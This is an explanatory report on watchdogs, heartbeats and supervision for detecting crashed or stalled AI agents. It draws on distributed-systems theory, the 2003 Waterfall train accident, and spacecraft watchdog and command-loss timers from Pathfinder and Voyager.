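# Watchdogs, heartbeats and supervision trees for detecting crashed or stalled AI agents

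## What an outside observer can tell about a silent agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools to search files, run code, send mail or place orders. Some agents now work unattended for days or weeks, and like any other program they sometimes crash or hang. A crashed program cannot report its own crash, so engineers set up something outside it to detect the failure and respond. These mechanisms predate language models. A watchdog is a timer or process that takes a fixed action unless something resets it in time. A heartbeat is a message that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A supervisor is a process that only starts, watches, stops and restarts other processes. A supervision tree arranges supervisors in levels, and each supervisor passes the failures it cannot fix to the level above.

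All these devices are used to infer an agent's state from a missing signal. Between the 1980s and the early 2000s, computer scientists worked out fairly exactly how far such an inference can be trusted.

### Where a run goes quiet

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its start until it finishes or is abandoned. The model only turns text into more text. The harness is an ordinary program that sends the model the goal and the record of the run so far, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model usually runs on a provider's servers. The tools may run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code, and they depend on outside services such as a database or a supplier's ordering system.

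Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent's own steps are short, so an observer watching only for activity would see almost none for more than three weeks, even though the run is working correctly.

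Other failures can produce much the same silence. The operating system may have killed the harness process for using too much memory. A tool call may hang, for example when a test started by the harness waits for a network reply that will never come. The model's reply often reaches the harness as a stream, a few words at a time, and the stream can stop midway while the connection stays open. How much is lost when a process dies depends on the system's layout. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a design where the harness and the code it executes share one container, so the run ends if the container dies. Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the harness apart from the sandbox and connects them through a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which the service can reconstruct the whole run.

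In this report, a crash means that the process running the agent has ended, as when the operating system kills the stock agent's harness an hour after the order went out and nothing remains to follow the delivery. In a stall, the process still exists, but its work has stopped and will not resume without intervention, as with the hung test if nobody gave it a time limit. A slow run is silent or late but will continue if left alone. Examples are the stock agent waiting for its manager and an agent whose model takes four minutes over a reply that normally takes twenty seconds. A loop without progress is a run that keeps taking steps that bring the task no nearer to its end, such as a coding agent that repeatedly applies the same patch, runs the same test and gets the same error. Such a run is not silent, so a watcher that checks only for signs of life will not detect it.

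An observer needs to distinguish a crashed or stalled agent from a slow one because the remedies differ. A restart fixes a crash and often a stall, but it harms a slow run by discarding good work or repeating it. If an agent repeats a manufacturer's parts order, for example, the manufacturer has to pay for both orders. But the cases are hard to distinguish from outside, as Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft proposal for a common format in which agents report their state: "A crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one."

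### Heartbeats, timeouts and health checks

A watcher can monitor a process with heartbeats or health checks. With heartbeats, the process sends the watcher a short message at regular intervals. With a health check, the watcher sends the process a request and waits for a reply. Both methods need a timeout, a limit on waiting after which the watcher treats the process as failed, because a dead process can't report its own failure.

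Both methods test the code that sends or answers messages, which may not be the code doing the work. If the harness sends heartbeats from a separate thread, a line of execution that runs alongside the main one, they continue while the main thread hangs on a tool call, and the watcher sees no sign that the run has stalled. If the harness sends heartbeats only between steps, they stop during every long model call, and the watcher can mistake a busy harness for a dead one.

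Gosmar and colleagues point out that a process can be alive and ready while its task properly waits for a person's approval, or while the model provider refuses its requests because it has exceeded a rate limit. A health check that returns only "serving" or "not serving" also misses both conditions. Gosmar and colleagues argue for heartbeats in large deployments because, if each of M observers polls each of N agents, traffic grows as N × M and agents behind firewalls need open inbound ports.

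### Why waiting longer does not settle it

A watcher cannot tell from silence alone whether a process has crashed or its next message is just late. If the watcher has heard nothing for T seconds, the process may have crashed just after its last message, or it may be working normally and its next message will arrive at T + 1. Up to time T the watcher has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows must give the same verdict in both. If the rule never declares a crash, it misses every one, but if it declares a crash after some finite silence, it will be wrong whenever a delay lasts longer than that. Asking the process does not help, since the answer may be slow too.

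Silence can prove that heartbeats have stopped if there is an upper limit on their delay. For example, if a process sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the network loses none, and each takes at most 5 seconds to leave and arrive, then more than 15 seconds of silence proves that the heartbeats have stopped. Computer scientists call a system asynchronous when it has no such limits. Agents are close to asynchronous, because a model call can take seconds or many minutes, and a reply from a manager on holiday can take two weeks.

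*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves a famous theorem that is related to this argument but concerns agreement. In its model, two or more deterministic processes each start with a 0 or a 1, exchange messages and must settle on a common value. No two processes may decide differently, and both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always picks 0. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but after any delay and in any order. The processes have no synchronised clocks and so cannot use timeouts. Under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. Every protocol that obeys the two rules has some possible execution in which at most one process fails, every message to a working process arrives, and no process ever decides.

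In the proof, a state of the whole system is open ("bivalent" in the paper) if both outcomes, 0 and 1, are still reachable from it. Some starting state must be open. If none were, we could line up the starting states so that neighbours differ in only one process's input, and somewhere a state bound for 0 would sit next to a state bound for 1. If the process whose input differs takes no steps, the others cannot tell the two states apart, so they decide the same value in both, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open state, and for any message awaiting delivery, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the system open. Repeating this forever, with every process getting its turn, produces an execution that never reaches a decision. No process crashes in that execution. The possibility of a crash is enough, because it means the protocol must be able to finish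 without any given process.

The theorem by Fischer and colleagues assumes, rather than proves, that a watcher cannot tell a dead process from a slow one. It shows how much a group loses without that ability. The problem does not affect a single watcher that decides alone, but it does affect several watchers that must agree on whether a run is dead and which replacement should take over its work. Fischer and colleagues write that their result does not rule out practical solutions. They call for models with realistic timing, or for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works when some processes are dead from the start, provided that a majority is alive and none dies while the protocol is running.

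### Detectors that may err

In 1996, Chandra and Toueg proposed a way around this problem in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*. They kept the model without time limits but added a detector that can make mistakes. Each process has a detector module that lists the processes it currently suspects have crashed. A module may list a working process by mistake and remove it later, and two modules may have different lists at the same time.

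Chandra and Toueg graded failure detectors by completeness and accuracy. Strong completeness means that every working process eventually and permanently suspects every crashed one. Weak completeness requires only that each crashed process is eventually and permanently suspected by at least one working process. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes. Few real systems could guarantee this, so they also defined weak accuracy, which requires only that at least one working process is never suspected. Each of these two grades of accuracy also has a relaxed form that has to hold only after some unknown time. Two grades of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes, but these reduce to four in effect, because processes can turn weak completeness into strong by sharing their lists of suspects, without losing accuracy.

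Completeness and accuracy are of little use separately, since a detector can be perfectly complete by always suspecting every process, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting any. But even a detector from the weakest of the eight classes, which combines weak forms of both, lets processes reach agreement as long as a majority of them keep working, even if the detector never stops making mistakes. This does not contradict the 1985 theorem, because no algorithm can build even that detector in a fully asynchronous system.

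In real systems engineers approximate it with timeouts. Chandra and Toueg sketch a scheme in which every process regularly sends an "alive" message to all the others. A watcher that times out on a process adds it to the list. If a message then turns up after all, the watcher removes the process and lengthens its timeout for that process. In many practical systems the timeout eventually outgrows the delays, at least for long enough to finish the work in hand. (Later detectors replace the yes-or-no verdict with a level of suspicion computed from past delays.)

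In that work, false suspicions can delay the agreement algorithm, and may keep it from ever finishing if the detector never stops misbehaving, but they never lead processes to decide different values. The work also describes Isis, a toolkit for fault-tolerant programs, which forced any wrongly suspected process to crash, so that the suspicion became true. An operator who kills an agent's process before starting its replacement does the same thing. This works only if the kill order gets through, and a watcher that receives nothing from a machine may well be unable to reach it.

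### What a quick verdict costs

A watcher that can make mistakes must balance false alarms, in which it judges a working process to have failed, against detection delay, the time between a process failing and the watcher detecting it. If a process sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses each one independently with a probability of 1%, a watcher that raises the alarm at the first miss will raise about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for two misses in a row reduces this to about 8,640 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.86 a day, and waiting for three reduces it to about 0.009 a day, or one in roughly four months. Each extra miss required divides the number of false alarms by a hundred but adds 10 seconds to the detection delay.

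| Misses before the alarm | False alarms a day, independent losses | False alarms a day, losses in bursts | Longest detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 43 | 10 s |
| 2 | 0.86 | 22 | 20 s |
| 3 | 0.009 | 11 | 30 s |
| 4 | 0.00009 | 5 | 40 s |

The delays are for a crash just after a heartbeat went out, and they exclude the message's travel time. The false-alarm rates are for one run, so an operator with a thousand runs would get about 860 false alarms a day under the two-miss rule and about nine under the three-miss rule.

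*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) turned this sort of calculation into a procedure. The operator specifies the longest acceptable detection delay, how rare false alarms must be and how soon the watcher must correct them, and the procedure returns the heartbeat interval and the allowance for lateness. In the paper's example, the network loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. The operator wants detection within 30 seconds and, on average, at most one false alarm a month and corrections within a minute. The procedure returns a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with a deadline 20.03 seconds after each sending time. Two later heartbeats could also arrive by that deadline, so a false alarm requires all three to be lost or late. This is the three-miss rule with detection guaranteed within 30 seconds.

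Chen and colleagues also found a fault in how most watchers set the timer, which is to restart it whenever a heartbeat arrives. If a heartbeat travels unusually fast, the timer for the next one starts early, making a false alarm more likely. A slow heartbeat just before a crash delays detection by as long as it took to arrive. They instead base the deadlines on when heartbeats are sent, which bounds the detection delay regardless of network conditions. The basic version of their method needs synchronised clocks.

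The third column of the table drops the assumption that losses are independent. It keeps the average loss at 1% but supposes that after one lost heartbeat, the next has an even chance of being lost too. Requiring one more miss before raising an alarm then only halves the false alarms, and the three-miss rule gives about eleven a day, compared with one in four months if losses are independent. Losses do cluster like this in practice. A router that restarts for 40 seconds drops about four heartbeats in a row from every agent behind it, so a watcher may declare a whole fleet of working runs dead at once. Chen and colleagues noted that heartbeats behave independently only if the sender spaces them far enough apart, and that the spacing needed depends on the system.

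In *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, Sotoma and Madeira (2003) took settings computed for independent losses and simulated them on traffic where losses came in bursts of up to 3, 7 or 12 messages, with five limits on the detection delay. The settings met the target for the time between false alarms in only 6 of the 15 cases at an average loss of 3%, and in 9 at 1%. Settings that took the burst lengths into account met it in all 15 cases at 3% and in 13 at 1%. The burst-aware settings send heartbeats more often and allow each one more time, so more of them must fail before the alarm. The simulated bursts were harsher than most because every length was equally likely, which Sotoma and Madeira say is rare in practice. Detection delay stayed within its limit throughout, so an operator who tested the watcher only by killing processes would not have noticed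 that false alarms were too frequent.

### Safe states

Once the alarm goes off, the agent's unfinished work has to be dealt with. A system is in a safe state when the agent's absence does no further harm, and ending the process does not by itself guarantee that. For example, if an agent switches off a monitoring alarm to do maintenance and crashes before switching it back on, the monitoring alarm stays off. An agent that crashes halfway through moving customer records leaves some in the old place and some in the new.

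Programmers normally put clean-up code at the end of the task or in an error handler, but both depend on the agent still running. A crash ends the process that would have run the code, and a stalled run never reaches it. An agent looping without progress could still run it, but the decision to stop would fall to the same model that keeps choosing useless steps. A slow run that the watcher has wrongly given up on may resume its task after a replacement has started. One remedy is to make its right to act a lease, which expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. The route to the safe state therefore has to exist before the failure, in a component that keeps working when the agent does not. Because some alarms will be false, a healthy run must also be able to survive that component's action.

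## The dead man's pedal in the Waterfall train accident, 2003

Long before software did, railways had to deal with operators who could no longer act. A train driver who collapses cannot apply the brake, so the train must stop without him. A dead man's switch acts when an operator stops giving a required signal. In a train cab, the driver usually gives this signal by holding a handle or pedal in a set position. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes.

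### How letting go stops a train

The dead man's switch works with an air brake that stays off only while there is enough pressure in a pipe running the length of the train. A compressor fills the pipe, which also fills a reservoir on each carriage. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each carriage lets air from the reservoir into a cylinder, which pushes the brakes on. The driver brakes by letting some air out of the pipe. The dead man's switch opens a vent that empties the pipe, which also happens if a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose.

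The train therefore brakes unless the driver keeps signalling. If the driver collapses and the signal stops, the brakes apply without a command, using energy already stored on each carriage. A false alarm delays the passengers but rarely hurts them.

### The accident

At 7:12 am on 31 January 2003, a four-carriage Tangara electric train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. It carried 47 passengers, a driver in the front cab and a guard in the rear cab. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reconstructed the next minute and a half from signal logs, because the operator, the State Rail Authority, had not yet switched on the train's data recorders.

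The train pulled out normally. About 70 seconds before the crash, its power handle went to full power. Drivers normally shut the power off soon after that and coast downhill, but this time it stayed on. The train entered a curve at about 117 km/h. The limit there was 60 km/h, and a Tangara overturns on that curve at about 110 km/h. All four carriages rolled over, and the train hit the posts carrying the overhead wires and the wall of a rock cutting. The accident killed the driver and six passengers and injured everyone else on board.

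The post-mortem found that one of the main arteries of the driver's heart was up to 90% blocked. The lack of blood around his body suggested that his circulation might have stopped before the impact. The investigators considered it highly likely that he was incapacitated, but could not tell whether he chose full power before he collapsed or moved the handle while collapsing. The Special Commission of Inquiry, a separate judicial inquiry, determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs had kept the pedal in position, according to the summary in Research Data Australia.

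The line's signals, a protection of the same general kind, did work. They depend on an electrical circuit through the rails and turn to stop when a train or a fault disturbs it. The overturned carriages disturbed the circuit of the opposite track, and a signal stopped an oncoming train with about 800 passengers about 4 km away. The signaller at Waterfall saw the same indication and at first took it for a track failure, because he knew the oncoming train had not yet got that far. A train, a broken circuit and a wreck all gave the same indication on his display, and any of them would set the signal to stop.

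### Why the pedal stayed down

A Tangara driver could keep the brakes off either by holding the power handle twisted or by holding a foot pedal in its middle position. Pressing the pedal too lightly or too hard applied the brakes, so a driver who slumped heavily onto it would stop the train. But a heavy driver's resting legs could press with a force between the two limits, which would keep the brakes off.

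The investigators measured the pedals of six Tangaras, including the crashed one. Setting the pedal took a force equal to the weight of 8.5 to 9.7 kg, but holding it there took only 4.0 to 5.5 kg. The operator had specified no minimum holding force. Once a driver had set the pedal, he could hold it with about half the force, or with just the weight of his legs if they were heavy enough.

To test whether an unconscious driver could hold the pedal in position, the investigators put three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight into a Tangara simulator. A person weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward on the pedal, held it in position by the weight of the legs alone. The driver weighed about 118 kg. A volunteer of his build could also hold the pedal with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or foot wedged against the cab fittings. A limp hand could keep the handle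 twisted too, but not reliably. The investigators repeated some of the scenarios on a moving train and got similar results. The tests cannot show where the driver's feet were, and the investigators called the explanation probable.

The dead man's equipment from the crashed train had worked as built, and it passed a functional test after the accident. Routine maintenance included a similar test, in which an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until an indicator lamp lit. Such a test shows that the pedal responds to a foot, but not whether an unconscious driver could hold it down.

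State Rail had known about the weakness for more than 14 years. In November 1988, the year the Tangaras entered service, one of its instructors wrote to the project manager that the weight of his legs held the pedal if he put his feet at the front of it, and that jamming his feet under a heater also held it. The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, but in March 1991 it accepted that a driver weighing more than 115 kg could in theory hold the pedal with the weight of his legs. A State Rail medical examiner recorded the Waterfall driver's weight as 116 kg in 2001.

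Railway Gazette reported that three successive safety reports then confirmed the instructor's account of the heater. Anderson, an expert witness, testified that he had also warned about the Tangaras in 1994 and 1999 and had recommended a device to check that the driver was alert. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that covered the hearings, a rail steering committee rejected the proposal, arguing that the train's motion would dislodge an unconscious driver's foot. The investigators' later tests on a moving train count against that assumption. The weakness was not limited to the Tangara. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, wrote in a report on another rail accident that the weight of the lower leg can keep a pedal at the correct pressure.

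Some drivers deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging the stick of a red signal flag between it and the desk, which left them free to move their feet. The investigators examined 29 Tangara cars and found matching wear marks in every one. In eight of them, someone had added a gum-like substance to give the stick more grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. They found no sign that the driver at Waterfall had ever wedged the pedal.

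State Rail inferred from the force on the pedal that the driver was conscious, but an unconscious driver or a stick could supply the same force. A heartbeat has the same fault if a separate thread keeps sending it while the agent's main thread hangs. The manufacturer's solicitors argued that every foot pedal has such limits and that State Rail's specification had not required one without them. They had a point, since raising the holding force would make a healthy driver work harder all day. Drivers already complained that the dead man's controls caused injuries similar to repetitive strain injury, and a stiffer pedal would have given them another reason to hold it down with a flag.

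### Why the guard did not brake

State Rail counted the guard as a second safeguard against a driver's collapse. The guard's cab had a valve that emptied the brake pipe, and the crew had tested it before leaving Sydney. Investigators from the NSW Ministry of Transport found the valve still closed after the crash.

To use the emergency brake in time, the guard first had to notice that something was wrong, and high speed was not a reliable sign. The train had been running fast for most of the previous quarter of an hour, as it was allowed to. Speeding was also common on the approach to the curve. In the last eight days of January, 77 of 209 trains covered that stretch too quickly to have kept within the speed limits. No alarm in the guard's cab warned of excessive speed, and he regarded the driver as careful. The guard was on his fifth early shift in a row, and his tiredness, as estimated by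 a fatigue model, was more than twice that of an average working week. His solicitors suggested that he had briefly fallen asleep, which he denied.

The guard said he recognised the danger only when the train failed to brake at the usual place. His warning was in effect the absence of an expected signal, and it came too close to the curve for him to act in time.

A guard who became suspicious earlier would still have had to decide to override the driver. A training workbook said that guards must be prepared to stop the train in an emergency, but their courses did not teach them to recognise a speeding train or give them practice in responding. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers about anything. Drivers expected a guard to try the intercom or the bell before pulling the brake, and a guard who did so would have lost several of the remaining seconds waiting for a reply that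 the unconscious driver could not give.

The guard's brake also stopped the train only if the guard applied it, whereas the pedal stops the train when the driver lets go of the controls. From outside, a guard who does nothing because he has checked the speed and is satisfied looks the same as one who is asleep or unsure of his authority.

### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device requires the driver to take a new action at intervals, so a leg resting on a pedal cannot satisfy it. If the driver does nothing before a timer runs out, the device shows a light and then sounds an alarm. If the driver still does not respond, it applies the brakes. In a task-linked device, ordinary driving actions such as moving the power handle or sounding the horn also reset the timer, so a busy driver sees few prompts. Watchdog timers in spacecraft use the same idea.

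By January 2003 several other fleets in New South Wales had vigilance devices, but the Tangaras did not. According to calculations in a study commissioned for the inquiry, the type of device fitted to the state's double-deck intercity trains would have applied the brakes at Waterfall soon enough to slow the train below its overturning speed.

The move to full power was probably the driver's last action, and it would have reset a vigilance device's timer about 70 seconds before the train overturned. A device that ran through its warnings in 60 seconds would have left about 10 seconds for braking, and one that took 70 would have left none. According to the investigators, only task-linked devices that also adjust to the train's speed could finish in under 60 seconds. They did not regard a vigilance device as a completely reliable substitute for a dead man's switch, which reacts at once if the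 driver does let go, because on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest warning cycle ended.

Shortening the interval between prompts reduces the distance a train can travel with nobody in control. At 100 km/h a train covers about 830 metres in 30 seconds and about 1,670 metres in 60. But more prompts also give drivers more practice at answering them. RISSB's *Vigilance Systems and Timing Cycles* (2025), a code of practice from the rail standards board for Australia and New Zealand, warns that drivers come to answer out of habit, without being fully aware of doing so. A drowsy driver can then keep a train moving, much as the driver's resting legs did at Waterfall, although a driver in cardiac arrest cannot answer the prompts. The board's earlier *Progress report* (2024) notes that these devices detect physical inputs and do not monitor alertness.

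One remedy for habit is to vary the interval, so that the driver cannot fall into a rhythm. ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, which sets out a confidential complaint from 2022 and the replies to it, cites interstate freight locomotives that wait a random 25 to 45 seconds before the first warning. The operator in the complaint had moved a class of locomotives to random intervals of up to 65 seconds after two incidents, saying that this prevented responses from muscle memory. The complainant replied that drivers on long hauls seldom touch the controls that reset the timer, so prompts could come every 25 seconds, each drawing the driver's eyes from the track to the warning light. The complainant's concern was that the driver could then miss a signal or a person on the line.

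Neither side supported its claims with accident figures, and the Australian standard prescribes no interval because the right one depends on the route and the train. Random timing is effective against a driver who presses the button to a rhythm, but less so against one who has learned to press whenever the light comes on.

After the accident, Sydney's suburban and intercity trains received task-linked vigilance devices in addition to the handle and pedal. The Special Commission also recommended automatic train protection, which slows or stops a train that exceeds its permitted speed or goes where it isn't authorised to. This took much longer. The state cabinet approved full funding for the electrified network and its trains, including the Tangaras, only in April 2016. *Waterfall Report 37* (2017), from the national rail safety regulator (ONRSR), still listed the recommendation as open.

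Automatic train protection measures the train's speed and position directly, so it works whether or not the driver is conscious. At Waterfall the limit before the curve was 75 km/h, and a system enforcing it would have braked the train well before it reached 117 km/h, even if the pedal was held down. However, it does not detect that a driver has collapsed if the train stays within its limits.

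## Watchdog timers and command-loss timers on spacecraft

Nobody can restart a spacecraft's computer by hand, and a command from Earth can take minutes or hours to arrive, so the spacecraft needs onboard equipment that detects a hung program and recovers without help. A watchdog timer resets the computer if the program stops signalling it, much as a vigilance device brakes a train if the driver stops responding.

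### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in its own circuit beside or inside the processor. It counts down from a set time, typically anywhere from ten milliseconds to a minute or more. The program resets the counter to its full value at regular points in its work, so the counter normally never reaches zero. If the program crashes or hangs, the resets stop and the counter runs out. The circuit then switches the computer's outputs to safe settings, for example by turning off motors and heaters, and restarts the computer.

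Some designs use two timers in sequence. When the first runs out, the second starts and the computer has a brief chance to save a record of its state, which engineers may need to find the cause of the failure. When the second runs out, the circuit restarts the computer whether or not it has saved the record.

A restarted computer also needs time to load its programs before it can reset the timer. If the timer starts counting too early, it restarts the computer before they are ready, and this can repeat forever. Many designs therefore delay the countdown after a restart.

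A program can also fail and still reset the timer. For example, a fault may trap the processor in a short loop that contains the reset instruction. The resets then arrive thousands of times a second, and the counter never gets near zero. A windowed watchdog accepts a reset only within a set period, for example 80 to 120 milliseconds after the previous one. It ignores an earlier reset or treats it as a fault. This catches the short loop, but not a faulty loop that resets the timer about every 100 milliseconds.

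### One timer for several tasks

Most spacecraft computers run several tasks, which are programs that take turns on the same processor. If only one task resets the watchdog timer, the watchdog monitors only that task. A common solution is to give each task a flag, a single bit in memory, which the task sets whenever it completes a round of work. A monitor program checks the flags at fixed intervals. If all are set, it clears them and resets the timer. Otherwise, it leaves the timer running.

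Suppose a lander's computer has one task that reads sensors, one that steers the antenna and one that compresses pictures. Each normally sets its flag several times a second. The monitor checks once a second, and the timer's limit is 1.5 seconds. At 10.2 seconds the antenna task sets its flag, and at 10.3 seconds it hangs while waiting for a reply from a motor.

| Time | Sensor flag | Antenna flag | Picture flag | Result |
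|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | set | set | set | Monitor clears the flags and resets the timer |
| 11.0 s | set | set | set | Monitor clears the flags and resets the timer |
| 12.0 s | set | missing | set | Monitor leaves the timer running |
| 12.5 s | set | missing | set | Timer runs out and restarts the computer |

The detection delay is 2.2 seconds, because the flag from 10.2 seconds still counted at the 11-second check. The longest possible delay is 2.5 seconds, which occurs when a task sets its flag just after a check and then hangs. If the sensor task alone had reset the timer, the computer would have kept running indefinitely with a stuck antenna.

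The scheme can also raise false alarms. If a large picture takes three seconds to compress and the task sets its flag only at the end, the watchdog restarts a healthy computer. Programmers avoid this by working out the longest time each step can take, or by setting the flag at several points within a long step.

The lack of such a check on each task became an issue in a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a car crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Toyota's electronic throttle control. Koopman (2014) and another software expert, Michael Barr, testified about defects in the system, and Barr argued that one of its tasks had probably died. According to EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware*, the watchdog was reset by a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware triggers at fixed intervals whatever the tasks are doing, so the resets could continue while tasks were dead. EDN also reported that one task handled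 all the fail-safe modes, and asked what would happen if that task died. The jury found that Toyota owed each victim $1.5 million in compensation, according to Barr's statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

NASA engineers had already examined Toyota's electronic throttle system for the US road safety regulator, in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). One of them, Michael Kirsch, told the U.S. Department of Transportation that NASA "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The Transportation Secretary went further, declaring that there was no electronic cause, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Barr objected that NASA had failed to find a specific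 defect but had not ruled out software, and Kirsch's wording supports his objection. But the verdict does not prove Barr's account of the crash. If the task had died, a second processor, as described at the trial, should have cut the throttle to idle about 0.2 seconds after the driver next pressed or released the brake.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it began collecting weather data, its computer began restarting repeatedly. In *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, Jones (1997) circulated an explanation based on a conference talk. Reeves (1997), who had led the spacecraft's software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), replied about a week later with a first-hand account in *What really happened on Mars?*

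A single processor controlled Pathfinder and exchanged data with the instruments over a shared connection in cycles of 0.125 seconds. In each cycle, a distribution task passed on the data that had just arrived, and then a scheduling task set up the transfers for the next cycle. Each task checked that the other had finished. The processor always ran the ready task with the highest priority. The scheduling task ranked highest, the distribution task slightly lower and the weather task near the bottom.

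Reeves traced the restarts to the following sequence:

1. The weather task locked a list that the distribution task also needed. Only one task at a time could hold the lock.
2. Before the weather task could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks took over the processor.
3. The distribution task started, tried to pass on new weather data and had to wait for the lock.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task got no processor time in which to release it.
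5. The scheduling task started, found that the distribution task had not finished and declared an error, which restarted the computer.

Engineers call this priority inversion because medium-priority tasks delay a high-priority one. Reeves describes the restart as triggered by one task's check on another and does not mention a countdown timer. As in the flag scheme, though, the computer restarted because a task did not report completion in time.

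The distribution task was slow rather than stalled, and it would have finished once the weather task had run briefly and released the lock. However, the connection's hardware began each cycle on a fixed clock, so late data could disrupt the next cycle. Reeves calls this limit a hard deadline. When a task has a real deadline, the watcher does not need to determine whether a late task would eventually have finished.

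### What the restart saved and what it left in place

Reeves says that the spacecraft lost none of the data it had already collected when it restarted, because its memory was preserved as long as the power stayed on. Jones wrote that every restart lost data, but Reeves was in a better position to know. A restart did cancel the rest of the day's commands, so the spacecraft did not complete those activities until the next day.

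A restart can clear a fault that arose by chance, such as a memory error caused by radiation. On Mars Pathfinder, a restart released the stuck lock but reloaded the same flawed software. The fault could recur whenever the spacecraft collected weather data while the medium-priority tasks were busy. That happened more often than Reeves's team had expected, because data rates from the surface were higher than in any test before launch and the spacecraft was doing more science. Software that counts restarts, as Erlang supervisors do, can at least detect that restarts are not fixing the fault.

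To find the cause, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on laboratory equipment. The flight software included a logging tool that continuously recorded what the operating system was doing, and it was already set to stop and print its record when this error occurred. The record was too large to send from Mars, but the laboratory copy could print it. Reeves wrote in *Priority Inversion* (1999) that the team reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and identified the likely repair in under 18 hours. He had earlier agreed with Jones that the team would never have found the fault without such tools.

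The fix was to turn on priority inheritance, an option that raises the priority of a task holding a lock to match that of a high-priority task while it waits for the lock. The weather task would then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and release the lock promptly. Wind River, which supplied the operating system, had left the option off by default to make the system faster.

The setting also changed every other lock of that type, so the team had to rule out side effects. Wind River's engineers concluded that the slowdown would be minimal and that the software would behave as before as long as only one task waited on each data channel, which was true on Pathfinder. After extensive tests, the team sent the spacecraft only the differences between the old and new software, and a program on board checked and installed them.

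The team had seen the fault before landing but couldn't reproduce it. They gave it a low priority because they were busy with the landing software and knew the spacecraft could survive a restart. They had tested its ability to restart several times in a row during the descent. Reeves maintained that these priorities were right, and the mission's survival supports him. But the dependable restart also made it easier for the team to land with an unexplained fault.

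Despite that confidence, the engineers were reluctant to restart the computer by choice at a critical moment. Shortly before the descent, a message from the spacecraft suggested that it might be running an old version of the software. The engineers had barely ten minutes to send a restart command, and the signal would take eleven minutes to arrive, so they had no time to query the spacecraft first. According to an account published by NASA (2013), they did not want to restart the computer so close to the atmosphere unless they were absolutely sure that the version was wrong.

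### Safe mode

A spacecraft that shuts down completely may freeze, run out of power or lose contact for good, so its safe state, called safe mode, keeps essential systems running. The spacecraft stops its planned activities, switches off nonessential equipment, keeps its power and temperature within limits, and waits for instructions.

NASA's two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977 to explore the outer planets, have several automatic responses of this kind. *Voyager Telecommunications*, by Ludwig and Taylor, describes one that handles serious computer errors. It typically stops the current sequence of commands, puts the computer in a known inactive state and waits for controllers on Earth. Another responds to low voltage by switching to spare hardware and then, if necessary, turning off equipment in a set order.

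Controllers can also put a spacecraft into a similar state themselves. In May 2010, when they could no longer decode Voyager 2's science data, they switched the spacecraft to sending only health and status data while they looked for the cause. They then planned to reset a single bit to its normal state, according to JPL's *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System* (2010).

Safe mode is no use during a descent because the spacecraft cannot pause, so Pathfinder had to keep going through restarts. Safe mode also depends on receiving commands, so a spacecraft whose radio receiver has failed will stay in it forever.

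### The command-loss timer

A command-loss timer is a software timer on the spacecraft that restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If none arrives within the time limit, the software treats the silence as a fault in the equipment that receives commands. On Voyager, the software then switches to backup components one after another until a valid command gets through.

If that fails, Voyager's software repeats the procedure, up to four times in all. It then turns the procedure off and relies on a stored programme called the backup mission load, which starts two weeks after the first attempt. This programme would keep the spacecraft taking measurements and sending them to Earth until it stopped working. Controllers stored the antenna directions for this up to 2025. Pathfinder had a similar provision. Reeves says that with a broken receiver, it would have carried out a 60-day mission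 on its own, including deploying its rover.

With a command-loss timer, the spacecraft monitors its operators, the reverse of an ordinary watchdog. A long silence might mean that the receiver has broken, a ground station has a fault or the controllers have forgotten to send anything, and the timer cannot distinguish these cases. Ludwig and Taylor note that a mistake or equipment problem on the ground can also set off the procedure. To prevent this, controllers usually send each Voyager a weekly command solely to reset the timer.

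It makes sense for the spacecraft to treat every long silence as a broken receiver, because that is the only one of these faults it can repair. If the receiver has failed and nothing switches to the spare, controllers can never command the spacecraft again. An unnecessary switch should do very little harm, provided that the spare works.

### Voyager 2 in April 1978

On 6 April 1978, Voyager 2 automatically switched from its main receiver to its spare because a seven-day timer had run out without a command from the ground, according to AmericaSpace's *A Troubled Start to a Triumphant Mission* (2014). Controllers ordered the spacecraft to switch back, but at first it did not respond.

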